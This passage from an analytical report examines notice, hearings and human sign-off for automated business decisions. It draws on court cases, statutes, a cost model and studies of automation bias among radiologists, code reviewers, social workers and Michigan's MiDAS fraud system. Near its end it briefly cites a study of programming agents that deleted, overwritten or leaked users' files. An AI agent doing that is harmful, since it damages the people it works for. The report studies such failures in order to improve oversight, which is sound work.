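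The city already gave notice, reasons, a chance to object in writing and later correction, but the Court held that this was not enough. Before payments stopped, recipients had to be able to speak to the person deciding, question witnesses and bring a lawyer at their own expense. The person deciding had to be impartial and give reasons. The Court's main reason was that stopping welfare by mistake can deprive people of "the very means by which to live" while they wait. People who are trying to find money for food are also poorly placed to fight a case.

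New York objected that hearings cost money and that it could seldom recover payments made before a hearing to people who turned out not to qualify. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted both points but thought prompt hearings and sensible use of staff would keep the cost down. In dissent, Justice Hugo Black complained that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating until it held a hearing.

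Six years later the Court refused to extend this to disability benefits. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a state agency had decided from medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. The Court set out three things to weigh when deciding how much procedure the government owes someone:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
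- the government's interest, including the money and work that the additional safeguard would take.

On the first point, disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so a worker who lost them might have savings or could turn to welfare. On the second, the decision usually rested on doctors' written reports, and a hearing is less useful for testing those than for settling a dispute over someone's honesty. The Court also considered that anyone who won later received full back pay. It therefore let the agency stop payments before holding a hearing, although it acknowledged that people waited more than a year for a decision.

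Eldridge had meanwhile suffered harm that back pay does not undo. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that a lender had foreclosed on the family's home and their furniture had been repossessed, so that Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed.

In *Mathews*, the Court decided only that Eldridge was not entitled to an oral hearing before his payments stopped. He still had far more protection than the retailer's supplier. The agency told him its provisional view and its reasons beforehand, and invited more evidence. People in his position could also see their file and reply in writing.

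The three-part test resembles the earlier rule for sign-off, except that a government agency must count the citizen's loss, whereas the retailer may count only its own. If the retailer had to apply the test, it would find that the supplier has a large interest at stake and no prospect of back pay. The supplier's evidence would be mostly invoices and order books, so a written reply and a phone call would probably be enough.

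### Why these cases don't bind companies

The Fifth Amendment binds the federal government and the Fourteenth binds the states, so neither gives anyone a right to a hearing from a private company. In 1971 Metropolitan Edison, a privately owned electricity company, cut off a resident of York, Pennsylvania, for not paying, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*. She argued that she should have had notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that the cut-off was not an act of the state, even though the state regulated the company heavily.

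The other dispute, *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1978), involved a utility owned by the city of Memphis, Tennessee. Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house that had once been two homes and still had two sets of meters, and they began receiving two bills. The contractor they paid to combine the meters did it wrongly, and the utility's computer kept billing them twice. The utility cut off their service five times. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, but nobody could explain the second bill or tell her where to take the problem.

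The utility had staff who could correct bills, but its final notices didn't mention them. The Court held that a notice must tell customers how to dispute a bill, and that customers must be able to make their case to someone with the power to correct it. It rejected the utility's argument that customers could sue afterwards, because losing heat and light even for a while is harmful in itself, and the sums in dispute are usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

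The Crafts also had to be entitled to continued service, and they were, because Tennessee law let a utility cut off customers only for a good reason. The retailer's supplier would probably fail on this point even if the retailer were a public body, because the supplier's contract allows cancellation. For companies, any right to prior notice has to come from a statute or a contract, and legislatures have so far created such rights separately for each group.

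### Rules that already protect staff and applicants

Germany gives employees the strongest of these rights, through elected works councils. Section 102 of the Works Constitution Act requires employers to hear the works council before every dismissal. Hyring's *Works Council (Germany)* puts the council's time limit at one week for an ordinary dismissal and three days for a summary one. A dismissal without a hearing is void, however good the reason for it. Mondaq's *Dismissal for health reasons* adds that giving the council an incomplete or inaccurate account also makes the dismissal void. The council cannot veto a dismissal, but if it objects on one of the grounds in the act and the employee sues, the employee can usually demand to stay in the job until the case ends.

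The council has more power over working hours. Section 87 gives it a right of co-determination over rotas and temporary cuts to normal hours, so the employer needs its agreement. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A German retailer whose software cut warehouse shifts without the council's agreement would therefore have acted unlawfully, unless an earlier agreement covered such changes. The council can block a new rota but not a dismissal, probably because a dismissed employee can go to court individually, whereas a rota affects everyone and rarely justifies a lawsuit.

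The system has gaps. According to Leapsome, which makes personnel software, employers have no duty to set up a council, and the workforce has to take the initiative. The council also does not represent the supplier or the customers.

The EU AI Act (2024) requires a much weaker form of notice. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and will apply to most workplace systems from December 2027. The law firm Freshfields finds it unclear whether the article creates a duty of its own or only refers to duties in other laws. *Recital 92* suggests that it creates one, since the recital calls for workers to have this information even when other duties to inform or consult them don't apply. Either way, the notice covers the system, not its individual decisions. The retailer's staff might learn in January that software would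 help plan their shifts, but hear nothing in June when it cut those shifts.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a report from an outside agency, such as a criminal record check, must first send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. The Act sets no waiting period, but many employers wait about five business days. This gives an applicant whose report contains another person's conviction a chance to point out the error before the job goes to someone else.

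The rule has two weaknesses. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry, but the employer doesn't have to wait for the result and may fill the job first. The rule also covers only reports from outside agencies, so an employer that ranks applicants with its own software doesn't have to give this notice. According to the National Law Review, a Delaware amendment that takes effect in January 2027 adds duties for companies that supply reports for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not those decisions involve software.

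### Rules that already protect suppliers and customers

Britain's Groceries Supply Code of Practice comes closest to what the garden furniture supplier needs, although it covers only groceries. It applies when one of the largest grocery chains stops buying from a supplier or significantly cuts its purchases. The chain must have genuine commercial reasons, give reasonable notice with written reasons, and offer a review by a senior buyer and an interview with its own compliance officer. A regulator, the Groceries Code Adjudicator, can investigate and impose fines. Suppliers have these rights against a private company without having to show that it broke a contract.

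The EU's platform-to-business regulation protects firms that sell through online marketplaces. A marketplace that closes a seller's account must normally give its reasons at least 30 days in advance, with exceptions for legal duties and repeated breaches of the terms. For a lesser step, such as removing one product, it may give its reasons when it acts. So a furniture maker that sells to shoppers through a retailer's marketplace would get a month's warning before losing its account. If it sold its chairs wholesale to the retailer instead, it would get only the notice its contract provides.

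The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in its Digital Omnibus, arguing that newer laws overlap with it. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, reports that the Council's position would repeal parts of it. The newer laws would not fully replace the 30 days. For example, the Digital Services Act requires a platform to explain a restriction by the time it takes effect, which leaves the seller no time to answer.

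Customers have the most protection where losing a service would cause immediate hardship. Regulators commonly require private utilities to warn households before disconnecting them. In Britain, a bank that closes a payment account opened since 28 April 2026 must normally give 90 days' notice, explain why and tell the customer how to complain.

Sometimes someone other than the customer needs the warning. McQuillin Municipal Law Report's *Notice to tenants required before city water shut-off* (1994) describes a federal appeals court ruling about a city that cut off the water to a rented building without notifying the tenants. The court held that this had deprived them of the chance to sue their landlord before they lost their water. The retailer's warehouse staff are in a similar position, because a decision about somebody else's order takes away their shifts.

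### The dispute over general notice

Each of these rules covers a specific decision. Lawmakers have disagreed much more about a general duty to tell people whenever software affects them. California's legislature passed such a duty for workers in September 2025, in SB 7, as part of a wave of state bills. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) reports that these bills often combined notice with access to data, a human decision and a right of appeal. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even harmless tools, and wanted the law to focus on misuse.

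Newsom's criticism of notices that describe systems is fair. An employer that has to announce every piece of software that helps make rotas will send a long list, and most workers will stop reading it. The criticism does not apply to a message telling one worker that software is about to cut three of their shifts and why. Requiring focused notices would have been a better solution, but SB 947, which Newsom signed a year later, does not require prior notice. It requires a human check, and an employer that relied primarily on software must tell the disciplined or dismissed worker afterwards, name a human contact and explain how to request the data.

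From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to give notice and let people opt out, although employers can restrict the opt-out, according to the National Law Review. Significant decisions include the assignment of work, so these rules could cover the retailer's shift cuts where SB 947 does not. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

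Colorado's new act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and applies when technology "materially influences" an important decision. The organisation must notify people at the point of interaction, such as when they fill in an application. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must tell them within 30 days, and they can correct inaccurate data and ask for a meaningful human review. Connecticut's act, in force since 1 October 2026, covers employment technology that is a "substantial factor" in a decision. Both acts therefore cover software that advises a manager, which California's privacy rules mostly leave out.

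California and Colorado require organisations to tell people early that software is involved. Neither state requires them to disclose an intended decision while they can still change it, so people learn the outcome late. In the EU, Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that the Commission's proposals would make it harder for workers to get reasons for decisions and challenge them in time to prevent harm.

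### What can go wrong with prior notice

If the retailer's software flags a supplier for possible false invoices, two days' notice gives the supplier time to move the money. Notice rules therefore usually exempt cases where notice would defeat the purpose of the decision. British banks need not give the 90 days when they suspect serious crime, and *Goldberg* cites earlier cases in which officials could seize spoiled food first and hold the hearing afterwards. The exemption should only delay the hearing, so the retailer could freeze the disputed payments at once and hear the supplier within a few days. It also needs a reason specific to the case, since otherwise an exemption for "possible fraud" would soon cover every supplier.

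Plans can also be commercially sensitive. A supplier that learns of a weak forecast might pass it on to a competitor, and a listed company is not allowed to reveal some plans to only a few people. The retailer can limit these problems by disclosing only the forecast for the supplier's own product, under a duty of confidence. It can also tell representatives who are bound to secrecy, as German works councillors are for trade secrets. Companies already announce much more sensitive plans. American employers with at least 100 employees must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, with exceptions for events they could not foresee.

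People who run large systems worry about the volume of objections. New York's officials pointed out in 1970 that most people did not challenge the end of their benefits. This makes prior notice less of a burden, provided the organisation holds hearings only for those who ask, as *Goldberg* allows. The effort of writing a good objection also used to keep numbers down, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds. An organisation may have to group objections that raise the same point, or deal with a representative. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* supports the second approach and calls for group rights to contest AI systems alongside individual ones.

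For the retailer, the main objection to giving notice is delay. Every day of waiting costs money, and a supplier that expects a cancellation might rush to cut its timber to show a bigger loss. The retailer can address this by asking the supplier to hold off new work during the notice period and paying it for the idle time. The retailer, which wants to change the plan, then bears the cost of waiting, and the supplier gains nothing by rushing.

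### A notice window for the retailer

How long should the window be? A longer one lets more objections arrive in time, but each further day costs as much as the one before and brings in fewer. Let o(t) be the share of wrong plans that objections stop when the window lasts t days. The average benefit of notice, less its cost, is

p × H × o(t) − (K + B + D × t)

The chance of a wrong plan (p), its harm (H) and the average loss from blocking good plans (B) are still 2 per cent, 400,000 euros and 490 euros. K is the cost of handling the replies, say 300 euros. D is the 1,000 euros a day that the retailer pays the supplier for holding off work. The shares in the table are assumptions, chosen because a supplier needs some hours to find its invoices but will rarely discover anything new after a few days.

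| Length of window | Wrong plans stopped | Harm prevented on average | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 25% | €2,000 | €1,790 | €210 |
| 2 days | 45% | €3,600 | €2,790 | €810 |
| 3 days | 55% | €4,400 | €3,790 | €610 |
| 5 days | 60% | €4,800 | €5,790 | −€990 |

A two-day window is the best of these. With the same figures, it is worth having only if a wrong plan would do more than 310,000 euros of irreversible harm, so the retailer should not use it for every small cancellation.

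Notice alone has a smaller net benefit here than sign-off alone, which yielded 2,360 euros. The retailer could also combine them by having a manager read the objections and decide before the two days are up. Suppose the manager again catches half of the wrong plans, and objections reveal 45 per cent of those the manager would have missed. Together they stop 72.5 per cent of the wrong plans and prevent 5,800 euros of harm. The cost is 2,940 euros, including 150 for the manager's time, so the net benefit rises to 2,860 euros. If the objections revealed only mistakes that the manager would have found anyway, the net benefit would fall to 1,060 euros. Notice is therefore worth adding to sign-off when the affected people know things that the manager doesn't, which is likely for this supplier.

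The supplier would receive the plan at noon on Monday, with the old and new sales forecasts, a list of the evidence that could change the decision, and the manager's phone number. It could reply until nine on Wednesday morning, and the manager would answer by noon that day. The retailer should also phone, because the owner of a small workshop may spend all Tuesday at a machine without opening an email. The justices in *Goldberg* said that a hearing must suit the people it is for.

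The staff's representative should see the whole plan on Monday, including the forecast that connects the shifts to the order. Workers without a representative could choose someone for this. Each worker who would lose a shift should get a message and a way to report hardship. The shift cuts should wait until the manager has answered the supplier, since there is no reason to send people home if the order goes ahead.

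For customers, a simple choice works better than a hearing. Suppose the plan moves 1,200 deliveries and the message lets anyone keep the original date. If 60 customers do so, perhaps because of a party or a house move, and each of their deliveries costs an extra 20 euros in transport, the retailer pays 1,200 euros. These customers benefit whether or not the forecast is right, so the calculation above should not include this expense. It is worth paying if keeping the date is worth more than 20 euros on average to each of them.

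As with sign-off, the retailer has little reason to do any of this voluntarily. A two-day window without sign-off would prevent an average of 540 euros in harm to the retailer and cost 2,790 euros. A supplier with enough bargaining power could write the window into its contract, and a works council could ask for one in an agreement on rotas. Smaller suppliers and workers without a council would need a law like the groceries code that also covered garden furniture and shifts.

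## Whether human reviewers catch wrong decisions

Sign-off is worth its cost to the retailer and the others affected only if the manager catches at least about a fifth of the wrong plans. The earlier calculations assumed the manager catches half, but nobody has measured the share for cancelled orders. The case for sign-off therefore depends on how well people review the work of machines, as does the argument that someone must be answerable.

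People who favor correcting decisions later or giving notice beforehand doubt that reviewers catch many mistakes. Their proposals also need reviewers, but a supplier who objects tells the reviewer where to look. A manager who signs off has to find the mistake alone.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes, errors of commission and errors of omission. A manager who accepts a bad sales forecast makes an error of commission by following wrong advice. If the manager never asks about the supplier because the plan doesn't mention it, that is an error of omission.

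Even experts often make errors of commission. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of an AI suggestion, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Sign-off would be worthwhile for the retailer if a manager did as well as the very experienced group, but would fall just short of breaking even if the manager did only as well as the inexperienced group.

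The retailer's manager may well do worse than the radiologists, because only one in 50 of the retailer's plans is wrong, compared with three in ten of the suggestions the radiologists reviewed. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing purchasing plans is a different task, but a manager who has approved 49 sound plans in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be sound.

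People may defer to machines partly because they defer to advice in general. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people gave less accurate answers after inaccurate advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Results from other studies differ on whether the source matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens also make correction harder, because they require a written reason to refuse but only one click to approve.

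Habituation is a change in how people use a system as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define it by comparing someone who has had an algorithm's help on every decision so far with someone who is getting it for the first time. Their definitions imply that

total effect of the help = effect on first use + habituation effect

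Suppose a tool raises the share of good decisions by 6 percentage points on the first day, but managers check less as they come to rely on it, which lowers the share by 8 points by the end of the year. The tool then does harm overall, although a one-day trial would have shown a benefit. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help took account of such changes, so there is little evidence on habituation. Trust doesn't always grow, since Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia who received risk scores for sentencing used them less over time.

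Some reviewers cannot catch wrong decisions however hard they try. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The legal tests of real involvement are similar. A manager who handles 200 approvals a day lacks at least the knowledge. Blaming that manager when a decision ruins a supplier creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The blame may not make people more careful, because some people defer to whatever an algorithm displays when it restricts their authority.

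### The code reviewers who approved more over time

The most detailed evidence on habituation to AI agents comes from programming, where a person normally has to sign off on an agent's proposed change to shared code before it takes effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals on the code-sharing site GitHub. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal parts, and compared the parts across all reviewers.

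| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the number of comments fell by 22 per cent. Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so. Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten points also cut their comments the most. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues, not closer reading.

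The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was sensible. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

None of the checks by Yu and colleagues settles whether reviewers became more lenient towards the agents' code or the agents improved. They compared the agents' code with code that people had written for the same projects. In January reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' code and 37.8 per cent of the human code, but by June they were approving the agents' code about ten points more often. This shows that reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but better agents would produce the same pattern. The number of reviews a person had done also predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. This is the best evidence that better agents don't explain the change,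 since new versions of the agents arrive by date. However, a person's later reviews always have later dates, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The fall in comments is also ambiguous, because reviewers usually comment on problems and better code has fewer of them. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would still inspect the code as closely as before, but such reviewers could do that and still leave fewer comments. Showing that reviewers missed more mistakes would require counting the faults in the code they approved. The study therefore makes habituation likely but does not prove it.

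A purchasing manager might behave like the programmers in the study, since both receive finished proposals from a machine, most of them acceptable, and can approve them or send them back. The typical reviewer in the study had done only 17 reviews, a number that a manager who sees one plan a week would reach in four months. But a programmer can see the whole proposed change and often run tests on it. If the code fails later, the team usually finds out and can restore the old version. The retailer's manager sees a forecast but not the supplier's workshop, and may never learn what a wrong cancellation did. Without that feedback, the manager's trust could drift further from the system's actual reliability.

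### Two field experiments with professionals

Professionals do better in some real workplaces than these results suggest. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a 17-month randomised trial that began in November 2020 in the child protection service of a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to take a child into foster care within two years. The score drew on the family's past records, not on the new allegation. Workers did not have to use it, but their notes mention it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

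The trial covered 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams could see the score, although this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An index of six hospital measures linked to maltreatment fell by about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care and those who did not, and this drop was statistically significant.

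Workers investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They did get better at choosing which children to investigate within each score group. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The notes of teams with the score also contained more about family structure and changes over time, so Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from searching through old records and left them more attention for the new allegation.

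In this trial, workers used an algorithm's score to make their own decisions, whereas sign-off has people review decisions an algorithm has already made. The law did not allow the researchers to let the software decide alone, so they simulated this by selecting the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the software's favour, that children investigated by the workers but not selected by the software would have come to no extra harm without an investigation. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better on child harm, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The result on fairness was clearer, as software alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them.

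The trial provides less evidence about habituation. The benefit was steady for children who entered in the first three quarters of the trial and disappeared for those who entered in the last quarter. Grimon and Mills point out that late entrants had little time to appear in hospital records, but the pattern would be the same if the workers had grown careless.

In the second experiment, the score that university admissions officers saw barely swayed them. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well, one trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applications, the software showed a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random. The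 two models' scores differed for 73.2 per cent of applicants, usually by one or two points.

If the officers had relied on the score, applicants who by luck received the higher one would have had a clear advantage. Their chance of admission was only 0.42 percentage points higher, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, however, so an effect of one point would still raise an applicant's chance by a quarter.

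The small effect does not show that the officers corrected the software, because they may have ignored the score or relied on it while disregarding small differences. Admissions decisions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment could not count mistakes. Lee and colleagues say their result is not a general endorsement of keeping a human in the loop.

In both settings the professionals had important information that the software lacked, such as a caller's allegation or an applicant's references, and the software gave them a score without a decision. The retailer's manager receives a complete plan, ready to approve. Results were less favourable in settings closer to the retailer's. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Reviewers can also make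 a decision worse by rejecting a recommendation. Albright found that Kentucky judges who received a recommended default for bail overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan provides a rare comparison of real decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS could find fraud and impose the penalty without anyone looking at the case, but some flagged cases went to an investigator.

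Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure about MiDAS, an error rate of 93 per cent. According to the Associated Press (2017), the figure came from a review of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. The state later reviewed every unappealed fraud penalty from the period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, from which the last column is derived.

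| How the state reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Most of the people cleared in this review had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The state had therefore been wrong about fraud more often than about the payments, which matters because the law set penalties of 400 per cent for fraud.

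The error rate was about half as high when humans were involved, but we can't tell from the figures how many mistakes the investigators caught. If 85 of every 100 cases the computer sent them were wrong, as in the other group, and they upheld all 15 sound ones, then a 44 per cent error rate among the upheld penalties would mean they stopped about 73 wrong cases and let 12 through. But the computer did not refer cases at random. If only 44 of every 100 referred cases were wrong to begin with, the investigators could have approved everything and produced the same figure. The agency did not announce how many cases they dropped, which would show which explanation is right.

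Investigators in Michigan failed to catch about 9,900 wrong accusations of unemployment insurance fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned 6,000 dollars in six weeks and was then laid off would seem to have earned about 460 dollars in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those in which they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. An investigator who used it would have confirmed the computer's mistake however carefully they read the file.

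A further 15 per cent of these reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, the information had arrived after the original decision and the agency considered it only in the review. These cases are fair evidence for prior notice, because asking the claimant would have revealed information that rereading the file could not.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting its computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and a state law later barred fraud findings without human verification. Staff still made mistakes. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of all cases, though these were not only fraud cases and people often brought new facts to the hearing. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited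 nearly nine years for a 20 million dollar settlement.

### Can oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a specialist in algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, final version 2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work gives false reassurance, so agencies adopt faulty systems that they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be watching.

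Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case democratically before the agency could go ahead.

Later research supports both sides. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a large experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with professionals in personnel and banking. The professionals followed discriminatory AI advice as readily as fair advice, as Green would have predicted. In the child-protection trial, by contrast, workers used a score without following it blindly, and their freedom to depart from it probably made the outcome fairer. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, defends oversight on broader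 grounds. It counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness alongside the avoidance of bias, so a reviewer could be worth having even where reviews find few errors.

Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms now looks too general, because some people can if they have information the software lacks. The worry about false reassurance has held up better, because it applies wherever an organisation requires a signature without checking what it achieves. Green's demand for evidence would suit a retailer as well as a government. The retailer would have to show that its managers catch wrong plans before relying on them to do so. The requirement for democratic approval is harder to apply to a company, since the public has no vote on its software.

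### What improves review

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes developers responsible for keeping overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also has causes in the organisation that uses the system, such as workload and incentives. Reviewers who know about the bias can still be swayed by it, and an on-screen warning does little for a manager who has four minutes to review each plan.

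The obvious first step is to give reviewers fewer cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of programming agents that had deleted, overwritten or leaked people's files, or could have. Frequent permission requests caused approval fatigue, and some users turned the requests off. The requests also showed the command but not its effects, so a damaging command could look harmless. In the paper's alternative, the agent works on a provisional copy, and the user is asked at the end to approve a list of the actual changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted people less. This is good evidence that the design reduces interruptions, but it does not show that people catch more wrong decisions when they review less often.

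Errors also remain rare when reviewers check fewer cases. If the retailer refers only its most expensive plans, the manager reads fewer plans, but still only one in 50 is wrong. The manager would see mistakes more often if the retailer also referred plans that are more likely to be wrong, such as those where two forecasts disagree.

Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Green said in 2025 that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Laboratory studies find that time pressure makes people stick more closely to the first number they see. In the Colorado trial, nearly all of the benefit came from reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but those may have been the harder cases, where help was most useful. There seems to be no comparison of longer and shorter reviews of the same business decisions.

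Still, the retailer would risk little by allowing more time. On the earlier figures, each extra percentage point of wrong plans caught is worth 80 euros per plan. Doubling the manager's time would cost another 150 euros, so it would pay for itself if the manager then caught two more wrong plans in every hundred.

The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers information that the software doesn't have. The social workers in Colorado knew the allegation, and Michigan's investigators got many cases right only after someone had spoken to the claimant. Grimon and Mills suggest deliberately leaving some information out of the software so that people have something to add. This is risky for the retailer because a forecast that ignores useful data will be wrong more often. The retailer could get the same benefit by giving the manager a source that the software doesn't have, such as a phone call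 to the supplier.

Reviewers still need to be able to check a decision when the software explains it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. "Sales will fall because searches for garden furniture are down 12 per cent" helps a manager who can look up the searches in a minute. For other reviewers, the explanation mainly makes the forecast sound convincing.

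Asking people to record a judgment before they see the system's answer also reduces over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods in 2021 and found that people liked the most effective versions least, so busy managers may well abandon them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public gave their own answer before seeing an AI's advice. The public switched to wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These rates are lower than the radiologists', but the tasks differ, and the study had no group that saw the advice first. The cadets were also as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. At the retailer, the manager could look at last year's sales and this month's orders, write down an estimate, and only then open the forecast. It is not yet known whether this works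 for decisions with several parts.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting cases it knows are wrong. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is hard to prove because the right answer is often unknown, but an organisation knows the right answer to a case it has planted. The retailer could slip 20 faulty plans a year into the manager's queue and intercept any the manager approves. A manager who catches half of all wrong plans would stop about ten, and one who catches a tenth would stop about two, so the retailer could tell whether sign-off is worth keeping.

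Planted cases may also sharpen attention. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Evidence from office work is missing. Yu and colleagues recommend related measures for code review but have not tested them. These include rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates beside the faults that emerged later.

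Protecting people who refuse has the least direct evidence behind it, although the Platform Work Directive already requires it. Lee and colleagues describe some indirect evidence from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a child-welfare hotline. Workers there departed from a risk score more often when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. This suggests that some professionals will refuse despite an obstacle, but it doesn't show how many more would refuse without one. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that refusing should at least take no more effort than approving.

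Job security alone may not be enough to get reviewers to reject wrong decisions. If the retailer pays its purchasing manager a bonus for keeping stock low, the manager has a financial reason to approve cancellations.

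## Who should sign when several departments are affected

Even without the bonus for low stock, the purchasing manager would be a poor signer for the retailer's plan. The cancellation improves purchasing's figures, but the lost shifts appear in the warehouse's records and the late deliveries in customer service's. More time or better training would help only a little, because the manager would still see only purchasing's part of the plan. The signer needs to see the whole plan and have the power to refuse it. Companies usually decide who has that power but give less thought to what that person knows.

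### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she learns nothing, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. Rubber-stamping is then a sensible response to not knowing enough, so telling her to take her signature more seriously will not change much.

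An AI system can take the subordinate's place. Suppose the retailer's operations director learns enough to form her own view of one plan in ten. She decides that one, and the system in effect decides the other nine, although she signs all ten. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss loses real authority when she has too many subordinates or too little time, and a system that produces plans all day can cause both problems.

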